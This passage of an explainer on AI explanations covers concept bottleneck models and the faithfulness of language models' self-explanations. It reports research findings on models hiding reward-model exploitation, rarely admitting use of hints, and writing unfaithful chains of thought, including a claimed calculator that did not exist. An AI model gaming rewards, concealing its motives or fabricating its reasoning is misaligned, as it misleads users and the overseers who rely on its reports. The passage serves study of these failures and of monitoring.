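Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, think learned concepts defeat the purpose of a self-explaining network. An ordinary network already adds up learned features in its last layer. A self-explaining network does the same, but uses a second black box to produce the weights. Lobet and Chiaromonte call an explanation "aligned" if it directly constructs the prediction. This requires that the importance scores come from the model itself, that a simple operation turns them into the prediction, and that they apply to features a person can fully understand. LIME fails the first condition. Their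 own networks, called PiNets, keep weights that vary with the input but apply them to features the user specifies, such as an image's pixels.

Even an aligned explanation can be worthless. In one experiment, a PiNet with a crude decoder, the part that produces the weights, classified pictures of simple shapes accurately, but its weights located the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. The early layers had in effect determined the answer, and the decoder produced weights that added up to it. The beer generator had the same problem, in that the answer formally depends on the reason but the network produces a reason that fits the answer. Better decoders, designed for images, produced weights that did pick out the shapes.

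### Concept bottlenecks

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) name a network's concepts in advance instead of guessing at them. The network first predicts these concepts and then computes the answer from those predictions alone. For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is the severity of arthritis.

Suppose the bank builds such a network to process a year of account transactions. It predicts three concepts on a scale from 0 to 1, and its last step is linear:

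risk = 0.05 + 0.1 × irregular income + 0.3 × heavy debts + 0.4 × missed payments

The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.5. One applicant gets these results:

| Concept | Predicted value | Adds to risk | Adds after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Heavy debts | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Missed payments | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Constant | | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.61 | 0.25 |

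The applicant proves that she never missed a payment and that the network misclassified a returned transfer between her own accounts as one. A loan officer sets the missed-payment concept to 0, the risk falls to 0.25 and the bank accepts her. If the officer had set irregular income to 0 instead, the risk would have been 0.59 and the bank would still have refused her. LIME doesn't allow this kind of correction, because editing its surrogate doesn't change the network's score.

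The three weights are the same for every applicant, so they also give a global account of the last step. They don't show how the network got from the transactions to the concepts. The correction also doesn't show what would happen if the applicant paid off her debts. Koh and colleagues stress that they change a concept's value inside the model, not the fact in the world.

#### Accuracy and corrections

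A bottleneck of ten concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.42 for the best bottleneck networks and 0.44 for a standard network. Replacing two of the predicted concepts with their true values, which came mostly from a single radiologist, reduced the error to about 0.3.

Identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes was harder. The standard network was wrong on 17.5% of photographs. A bottleneck network was wrong on 19.9% when Koh and colleagues trained its two steps together, and on 24.0% when they trained them independently. But the independent version gained the most from corrections, probably because its last step had learned from true concept values. On the x-rays, one jointly trained network whose training gave too little weight to the concepts got slightly worse when the researchers corrected it. A designer may therefore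 have to choose between a network that is more accurate alone and one that a person can correct. The gains on birds are optimistic, since the simulated expert never made a mistake.

Concepts gave some protection against relying on the background, as the husky and wolf classifier did. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to learn to associate it with any of them.

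They also compared training a network on concepts with looking for those concepts in a standard network afterwards. They trained simple linear models to detect the bird attributes in a standard network's activations, and these were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. An engineer who knows which concepts matter will do better to train the network on them than to rely on it learning them without that training.

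### What a concept's value can hide

The last step of the loan network uses the number 0.9, which the display shows as "yes". Suppose two applicants have both missed payments, and both score 0.2 for irregular income and 0.4 for heavy debts. The network gives the first applicant 0.9 for missed payments and the second 0.7, because people in the first applicant's postcode default more often. Their risks are 0.55 and 0.47, so the bank refuses the first and accepts the second. The display correctly shows "missed payments: yes" for both, but it doesn't show that the postcode affected the scores.

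Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that it happens even when the concepts have nothing to do with the task. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct value was always "no". They then trained a second network to predict from the two concept values whether the digit was odd or even. It should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The strength of each "no" varied with the shape of the digit, and the second network used that variation. The second network could not have influenced how the concepts were learned, because the first was already trained.

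Training both steps together makes leakage worse when a concept is missing. In another of their tests, the answer depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true yes-or-no values of those two scored 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck scored 0.999 because its two concept values also carried information about the third quantity.

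Rounding every value to yes or no would remove the difference between the two loan applicants, but extra information can still get through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits. Preventing the network from using any information beyond the concepts can also greatly reduce accuracy, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out. The bank's engineer can at least compare the network's accuracy with rounded and unrounded values. If rounding lowers accuracy a lot, the score probably doesn't depend on the three concepts, and the bank needs better ones.

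A network can also predict a concept accurately for the wrong reason. It might predict wing colour from the beak, for example, if the two go together in the training photographs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc tools to bottleneck networks and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports that existing models often fail to connect concepts to the right regions of an image, and proposes a design to correct this. Engineers still need tools for analysing these networks from outside, because the networks' own explanations do not reveal such errors.

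### Concepts without human labels

People have to label the concepts before training. The bird dataset has 112 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 1.3 million labels. These labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced each one with the attribute's majority value for that species.

Newer methods try to avoid this work. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts and a network that matches images to text scores how well each concept fits each picture. Because the concept values are scores rather than a plain yes or no, a user who wants to correct one has to choose a replacement number, and it is not obvious which number means "she never missed a payment".

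MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (March 2026) reports a method that aims for better accuracy and shorter explanations. The method takes its concepts from an already trained vision model. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, a sparse autoencoder extracts what the model has learned by breaking its activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model that can process images then describes the features in plain words, and the converted model uses at most five of them for each prediction. On bird species and skin lesions, it was more accurate than earlier concept models but less accurate than models without a bottleneck.

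This method begins as interpretation, when an outside tool analyses a finished model, and ends as explanation, because the new model computes its answers from what the tool found. Its weak point is that the language model may name a feature slightly wrongly. The feature may really determine the diagnosis of a skin lesion, but a doctor would see only the name. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of California, San Diego, combine discovered features with concepts that people define in advance, so people choose at least some of the names.

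### Writing a sentence about the answer

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) tried both designs on the same task, in which a network decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Paid workers wrote reasons for the answers in a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence has an adult holding a stick and the second has the adult walking away empty-handed. The worker's reason was "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

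In the answer-first version, the network chose a label and an added part wrote a reason for it. The labels were right 83.96% of the time, almost the same as the 84.01% for a network that gave no reasons. Camburu and colleagues graded the reasons by hand for 80 correctly labelled pairs, and only 34.68% were correct. An automatic comparison would not have revealed this, because the network's sentences overlapped with human ones about as much as the human ones overlapped with each other.

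In the reason-first version, one network wrote a reason and a second network chose the label from that reason alone. Label accuracy fell to 81.71%, while the share of correct reasons rose to 64.27%. The order of the steps doesn't account for the whole increase. The best reason-first network used attention, and without it the share was 49.8%. The researchers had also selected the networks by different criteria, choosing the answer-first network for its labels and the reason-first networks for their writing.

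Computing the label from the sentence doesn't ensure that the sentence is a good reason, either. The second network found the right label 96.83% of the time when given reasons written by people, because the wording usually reveals the label. A badly reasoned sentence can also reveal it. For example, one reason-first network labelled a pair correctly from a sentence that gave only one of the three reasons needed.

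#### Reasons for a car's movements

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, trained a network to predict a car's acceleration and changes of course from dashboard camera video, using attention over regions of the picture. They then froze this network and trained a second one to write explanations such as "because the light is red", so the second network has no effect on the driving.

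Kim and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the driving network's internal state, from rationalizations, which only justify its behaviour afterwards. An earlier system, described in *Rationalization* (2017), was openly designed to produce rationalizations. To make their own explanations introspective, Kim and colleagues tied the attention of the network that generated the explanations to that of the driving network. One version used the same attention map for both networks, and another penalised differences between two separate maps. In one scene, the driving network's attention was on the vehicle ahead. The explanation networks with tied attention mentioned a slow car in front, while one without it gave a turn to the right as the reason.

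Three judges rated the sentences for 250 video clips. A majority accepted 66.0% of the sentences from the version with the penalty, 64.0% from the untied writer and 62.4% from the version with the shared map. The top two versions differed by five clips, so tying the attention barely affected how convincing the sentences were. It may have made them more faithful, but the ratings don't measure faithfulness, and attention is an uncertain guide to what a network uses.

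The training sentences are a bigger problem. The researchers asked people to watch videos of human drivers, imagine themselves as driving instructors and write down why the driver acted. Nobody could write down the driving network's reasons, because nobody knew them. A network trained to write explanations from these sentences learns what an observer would say about the scene.

### CW-Net: showing a safety driver the planner's concepts

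In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional published a system in *Nature* that adds a concept bottleneck to a car's planner. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains how it works. The planner is a network that condenses camera and laser sensor data into an internal summary, then turns the summary into a path for the car. A new module in the middle of the planner, CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), converts the summary into concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner must use those concepts to choose the path.

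The labels came from a dataset of 130 million driving scenes, each marked with several concepts. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the decisions of existing planners, so that it would not make the car drive worse. Its driving ability differed from that of leading driving algorithms by under 1%, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). Tomov, a Motional researcher, was one of the paper's senior authors.

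The team installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with an experienced safety driver and collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The planner was an early experimental version with known gaps. A display in the car showed the concepts behind the planner's decisions as it made them.

The car once kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. According to the display, the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle ahead, but there was no such vehicle. The display had apparently given the planner's actual reason for stopping, which the researchers needed to know to fix the fault.

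The car also stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net showed that it wasn't. The planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. MIT News and Tomov differ on the cause. MIT News says the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov says the car detected the cyclist but the experimental planner did not base its decisions on this. Either way, only the emergency system was preventing an accident, and the driver became more cautious. A network trained on observers' sentences could easily have written that the car stopped for the cyclist, because that is how it looked from the passenger seat.

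The researchers measured whether people could predict what the car would do next. The explanations helped the safety driver in surprising situations on the track. In larger online studies, non-experts who saw simulations of real situations from Las Vegas also predicted the car's behaviour significantly better with the explanations. MIT News does not report how large the improvement was. Better predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlighting showed. The two road cases offer more persuasive evidence of faithfulness. In one, the researchers removed the cone, and in the other, follow-up analyses confirmed that the backup system had stopped the car for the cyclist.

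The MIT and Motional researchers call the explanations causally faithful because the planner can't choose a path without the concepts. This ties the explanation to the decision more closely than in any network that writes its explanations as sentences, but it has the same limits as other concept bottlenecks. The value behind "close to cyclist" could carry information about something else in the scene. The claim also applies only to the planner with CW-Net inside it. CW-Net was trained to make the same decisions as existing planners, which might reach them for different reasons. This matters little to a passenger, because the car follows the modified planner, but an engineer who wants to repair the original planner would still have to test whether it makes the same mistake about the cyclist.

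## Language models explaining their own answers

The networks that rated beers and planned a car's path could give reasons only because their designers had built in a part for that purpose. A large language model doesn't need one. Anyone can ask it why it gave an answer, even a customer who can reach it only through a chat window. The same network that wrote the answer will then write the reasons, usually in a few sentences. Researchers call these reasons self-explanations. The bank's loan network can't provide them because it outputs only a number. A self-explanation usually covers one answer and is usually meant for the person who asked the question.

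### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose someone asks for 17 × 24. If the model first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add two numbers that are already in the text. Researchers call such written reasoning a chain of thought, and it can be part of the computation that produces the answer. If the model writes 408 first and the steps afterwards, the steps can only explain the answer after the fact, because they did not exist when the model produced it.

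A model's answer doesn't always depend on the reasoning it writes first, though. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested this in Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it. If a model still answers 408 after the 340 in its reasoning is changed to 350, the answer didn't come from that line. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

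Even when the answer depends on the written reasoning, the reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates causal faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the written reasons, from explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the reasons reflect how the model decided. Suppose a user mentions that a professor favours answer B, and the model then argues for B without mentioning the professor. The answer may well depend on the argument, but the professor's opinion determined which argument the model wrote.

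Lyu and colleagues, whose work Young also describes, have the model translate a question into a computer program and then run the program, so its steps do produce the answer. But the method works only for questions that a program can express, and it doesn't show why the model chose that translation.

### What training rewards

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, which includes many explanations people wrote of how they add, diagnose or decide. Imitating these explanations well reduces the model's prediction errors, even if they don't describe what its own network does when it adds. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, offer this as the reason Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its own addition incorrectly. The car that learned its explanations from imagined driving instructors had the same weakness.

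Later stages of training don't correct this by themselves. People who rate a model's replies see the text but not the activations, so they can reward reasons that seem right without being able to check whether those reasons are true of the model. When a program checks the final answer, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning is honest or invented. Young reports that in a 2025 study by Anthropic, training with this kind of automatic check made reasoning only modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. When models learned to exploit hints to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

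Developers also cannot simply collect faithful explanations and train a model on them. Cheah and colleagues point out that an explanation's faithfulness depends on what influenced the particular model giving it, so an explanation that is faithful for one model may be unfaithful for another, or for the same model after more training.

Training can also directly reward a model for not disclosing why it answers as it does. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit known quirks in the program that scored its replies, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and penalised it for mentioning them. The finished model did not disclose this motive when asked. Lindsey and colleagues then found an internal feature for these quirks that was active in all 100 conversations they tried. The scoring program also gave higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself,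 and suppressing the relevant features cut the probability of that verse from about 48% to about 12%.

### Two accounts of one sum

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught in school, which was not the method it had used, although nobody had trained it to hide how it adds.

To see how the model had reached 95, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable stand-in for part of the network. The stand-in has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and many match a concept a person can name. The researchers traced which features had contributed to the answer. On one route, features for roughly 36 and roughly 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5, and the nearest such number to 92 is 95.

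The model's explanation is partly right. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, so the "6 + 9" step corresponds to something the network does. But the routes the researchers traced contain no carrying, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate.

The interpretation and the explanation of this answer conflict, and the interpretation has better evidence behind it. The stand-in reproduces the network imperfectly, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, but they could test parts of the interpretation on the real network. The feature for "6 + 9" was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, which required adding a volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed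 from 1995 to 1998, as their interpretation implied it would.

#### Chains of thought that do and do not match the computation

The model explained the sum after giving its answer. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. In one, it had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and the features showed that it did, so this chain of thought was faithful.

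In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign that it had done any calculation, but they could not rule out one that their method missed.

In the third, the user claimed to have worked out that five times this cosine was 4. The model worked backwards from that answer, dividing 4 by 5, and then gave 0.8 as the value of the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, a false suggestion made the model second-guess itself somewhat, but it still gave 8 as the square root of 64.

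All three chains look like ordinary working, so a reader could not have sorted them by style. The researchers sorted them by tracing features, but they chose problems where they already suspected what they would find, and they could not explain why the model used the user's answer. Anthropic says that understanding such a trace takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Most research on self-explanations therefore uses quicker tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

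### Hints that change the answer

One way to test a language model's explanation is to introduce a known influence on its answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. The tester asks a question, asks it again with a hint towards a particular answer, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of these cases in which the model's reasoning cites the hint. Suppose a bank has a language model assess 200 loan applications, then assess them again with a note on each that the branch manager expects a refusal. If 50 assessments switch to refusal and 20 of those cite the manager's expectation, the score is 40%.

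In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of adding cues to a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions them. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was in the same position, and in others an authority figure endorsed an answer. The models' answers shifted towards those the cues suggested, but their explanations did not mention the cues.

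Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models that had learned to reason at length before answering would mention hints that changed their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong option. The hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found that the reasoning credited the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it.

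The results varied with the kind of hint and with the judge. Young also scored the cases with a keyword search, then had three other language models vote on the doubtful ones. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to the first position and rarely had any effect.

| Hint | Credited, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Credited, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
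| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data attached to the question list it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably comes from what each judge counted. A keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a chain of thought mentions the professor's view, includes a promise to check it independently and then reaches the same option, the keyword search would count it as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 might not. The measured rate at which models admit to following a hint therefore depends on the judging method, even for one set of transcripts. Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%,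 almost twice the figure in Anthropic's study. He suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model may all have contributed.

Most users read the final answer, which often leaves out the hint even when the reasoning mentions it. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked for one option, and a short reply has little room to explain how the model chose it.

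A model may also switch to the suggested option by chance, because its answers can vary between runs. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, where a random guess is unlikely to match the hint, and by keeping only those that the model answered correctly without the hint.

A good score on planted hints doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The test also becomes less informative as models improve, because it can't score a model that has stopped following hints. Such a model's reasoning may still omit other influences on its answers.

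### Asking the model what would change its answer

A refused applicant often wants to know what would have changed the decision. A language model that made the decision can answer this question, and anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running it. If the answer is that the model would have accepted the application with £2,000 less debt, the checker lowers the debt by that amount and resubmits it.

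*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) described the counterfactuals that models generate to explain their own answers as unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) found that reliability depends heavily on model size. The study tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where the model had to decide whether one follows from the other. Each model classified a text, tried to change its own classification by editing the text as little as possible, and then classified the edited version afresh.

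With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model, which has one billion weights, made edits that changed its own verdict on 3% of the film reviews. The rate was 82.4% for the 70-billion version and 94.0% for the largest Qwen model. Across all the settings, each doubling in size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points. The largest models also concentrated their edits more on the words that people had marked as evidence.

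An edit that changes a model's verdict can still explain very little. In one example from Kalyvas and colleagues' paper, the model turns a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging into one that calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Because every word of praise or blame has changed, the edit doesn't show which words mattered. Similarly, erasing all of an applicant's debts might reverse a refusal without showing how much debt was too much. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text each edit preserved, but did not search for smaller edits that would also have changed the verdict.

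Asking the model to list the words behind its verdict before editing them usually made the edits smaller and closer to human judgement. It did not consistently make them more faithful, and for the largest Qwen model on film reviews the success rate fell from 94.0% to 82.9%. Asking for the reasons first can therefore make an explanation look better while making it less faithful to the model.

Different self-explanations from one model may be inconsistent with each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' rankings of influential fields agreed only to a limited extent with their own counterfactuals. Post-hoc tools gave substantially more reliable accounts but took far more computing. As a compromise, the paper's system, Ellmer, uses the self-explanation to guess where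 to look and then checks it with a post-hoc tool. This seems sensible, because a self-explanation can save time as a first guess even if it isn't faithful.

### Does the explanation help predict other answers?

The most encouraging evidence comes from a test that uses no planted hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model writes that it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of the patient's age, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

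They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions built from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For the datasets of patients, employees and the like, they paired each case with a real one that differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first case and the model's answer to it, and predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

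gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%.

Every model's explanations helped observers, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The conclusion was the same for chains of thought as for explanations written for users. Observers also learned more from a model's own explanation than from another model's explanation of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain more than general knowledge about what sounds reasonable, since a stronger model should have more of that knowledge.

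Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle sounds general, so a reader would expect the model to go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

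These failures did not usually involve sensitive characteristics. When models predicted income, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the two people differed in education, but differences in sex, race or age had no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most to the task. Their moral dilemma shows that models can also fail in other ways.

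An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers without describing how the model produces them. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would let an observer predict the model's answer to 37 + 59, and to every other sum it gets right, though the model doesn't add that way. An explanation that passes this test describes the model's behaviour in similar cases, which is often all a user needs, but an engineer who wants to repair the model also needs to know the mechanism.

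### Training models to give faithful reasons

If ordinary training doesn't reward faithfulness, developers can try to reward it directly. Cheah and colleagues did this in July 2026 with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They added text to a question and checked whether the answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. With the word "secretly" added, it might answer that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if adding the word changed the answer, and leave it out otherwise.

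During training, an explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned the insertion exactly when the insertion had changed the answer, and 0 otherwise. To evaluate the result, Cheah and colleagues used the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset. Suppose an insertion changes the answer in 50 of 100 cases. A model that mentions it in 40 of those, and in 10 of the other 50, has a correlation of

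(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gains nothing.

For random inserted words, the trained Llama model scored 0.536 and the Qwen model 0.404. If a model's mistakes are evenly spread, a score of 0.536 means it is right in about 77 cases out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The training also worked on kinds of questions the models had not practised, but it transferred poorly from one kind of insertion to another. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 when the insertion was a hint such as a teacher's opinion, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

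A separate experiment shows that models can learn to recognise an influence on their answers without mentioning it in their explanations. Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552 for random words. But when asked to explain their answers in the usual way, the models still tended to leave the influence out or to write that the word had no effect.

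The gains from rewarding faithful mentions may be smaller than they look. The researchers recorded which insertions changed the answer before training and did not update these labels as the models changed. A model could therefore score better partly because its decisions had changed to match the old labels. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they treated an insertion as irrelevant. Shorter explanations lower the risk of a wrong mention but give the reader less information.

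*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, February 2026) trained much larger models, with up to 235 billion weights. It rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. When the reasoning didn't allow a correct prediction, the first model rewrote it to admit the influence of a hint, and training used the new version if the second model could then predict correctly. The training discouraged the first model from hiding a hint's influence, but not from following the hint.

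They measured success by how well a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell whether a hint changed the answer:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A monitor that catches a quarter of the influenced answers and raises no false alarms scores √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5. Training raised this score by 35 points out of 100, and worked better than describing the test in the prompt. On general questions without planted hints, training improved prediction by only 2 points. It also did not generalize to hints against an answer instead of for one. The models may mostly have learned to report one familiar type of influence, which would still help a monitor looking for that type.

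### Should explanations be judged by their usefulness?

In *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues doubt that the existing tests suit self-explanations at all. They argue that language models violate each of the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind tests of faithfulness. A language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Removing a comma can change its answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. It may also hardly use the input, as some models still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

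They would therefore pay more attention to whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps people make better decisions. A doctor could weigh a model's arguments for and against each diagnosis without assuming that they describe how the model works. A language model could also put the output of a tool such as SHAP into plain words for an applicant, though Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that it might add causes that the tool did not find. Researchers could test these uses by comparing how accurately and quickly people decide, and how often they make harmful mistakes, with and without the explanations.

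Other work supports part of the complaint. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' self-explanations by two published measures of faithfulness and found that the measures could disagree substantially. Young's two judges also disagreed substantially.

But most of these objections are reasons to build better tests. Mayne and colleagues did not run each question several times, and they mostly used artificial edits instead of real cases. Later tests can change both. If a model says that certain words influenced its answer, but removing them makes no difference, this is evidence against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. In a footnote, they also set aside tests based on prediction, although those tests have produced the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. Their claim that language models have no access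 to their own decision process is hard to reconcile with the finding that a model's own explanations are more informative than a stronger model's.

The best argument against replacing faithfulness with usefulness comes from a paper that itself advocates usefulness. It says that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and calls actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. It also cites studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also treats usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities, because a readable and persuasive account can give people unjustified confidence.

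Faithfulness matters more when the reader cannot check the reasons without the model. The schoolbook method proves that 36 + 59 is 95, however Claude 3.5 Haiku computed it, and a doctor can compare an argument for a diagnosis with the patient's test results. But if a language model refuses an applicant a loan and gives low income as the reason, she can confirm only that her income is low, not that this was why it refused her. The law requires the lender to disclose the factors it actually considered, and she may spend a year acting on the reason she was given.

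## Models trained to put their internal states into words

When a language model explains its answer, it writes more text, which may have little to do with the activations that produced the answer. Some researchers therefore train a language model to take activations as input and describe them in words. An engineer can then read a few sentences about the activations instead of mapping them with t-SNE.

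These descriptions are hard to classify as interpretation or explanation. The model that writes them is a separate program, as LIME is. Engineers record activations from the original model and feed them to the describing model, which they could delete without changing any of the original's answers. The readers are nearly always researchers. The descriptions still resemble explanation because the describing model has to learn how to write them and usually starts as a copy of the original.

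*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, traces the hope that a system could explain itself back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that followed written rules and had a component for explaining its decisions. A neural network has no such rules to look up. Tim Miller, who reviewed social science research on explanation, proposed that a system keep a model of itself to use in its explanations. Causal self-talk, a method from 2022, applied a similar idea by training agents in a simulated 3D world to send themselves messages over time, so that the messages both described an agent's state and influenced what it did next.

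### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses three copies of one language model. The first, the target, stays fixed. The researchers record its activations at one layer while it processes text, which gives one vector for every token. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives one of these vectors and writes a description of it. The third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone.

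If h is the original vector, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt vector, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the vectors. A reconstructor that always output h̄, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always outputting h̄ gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

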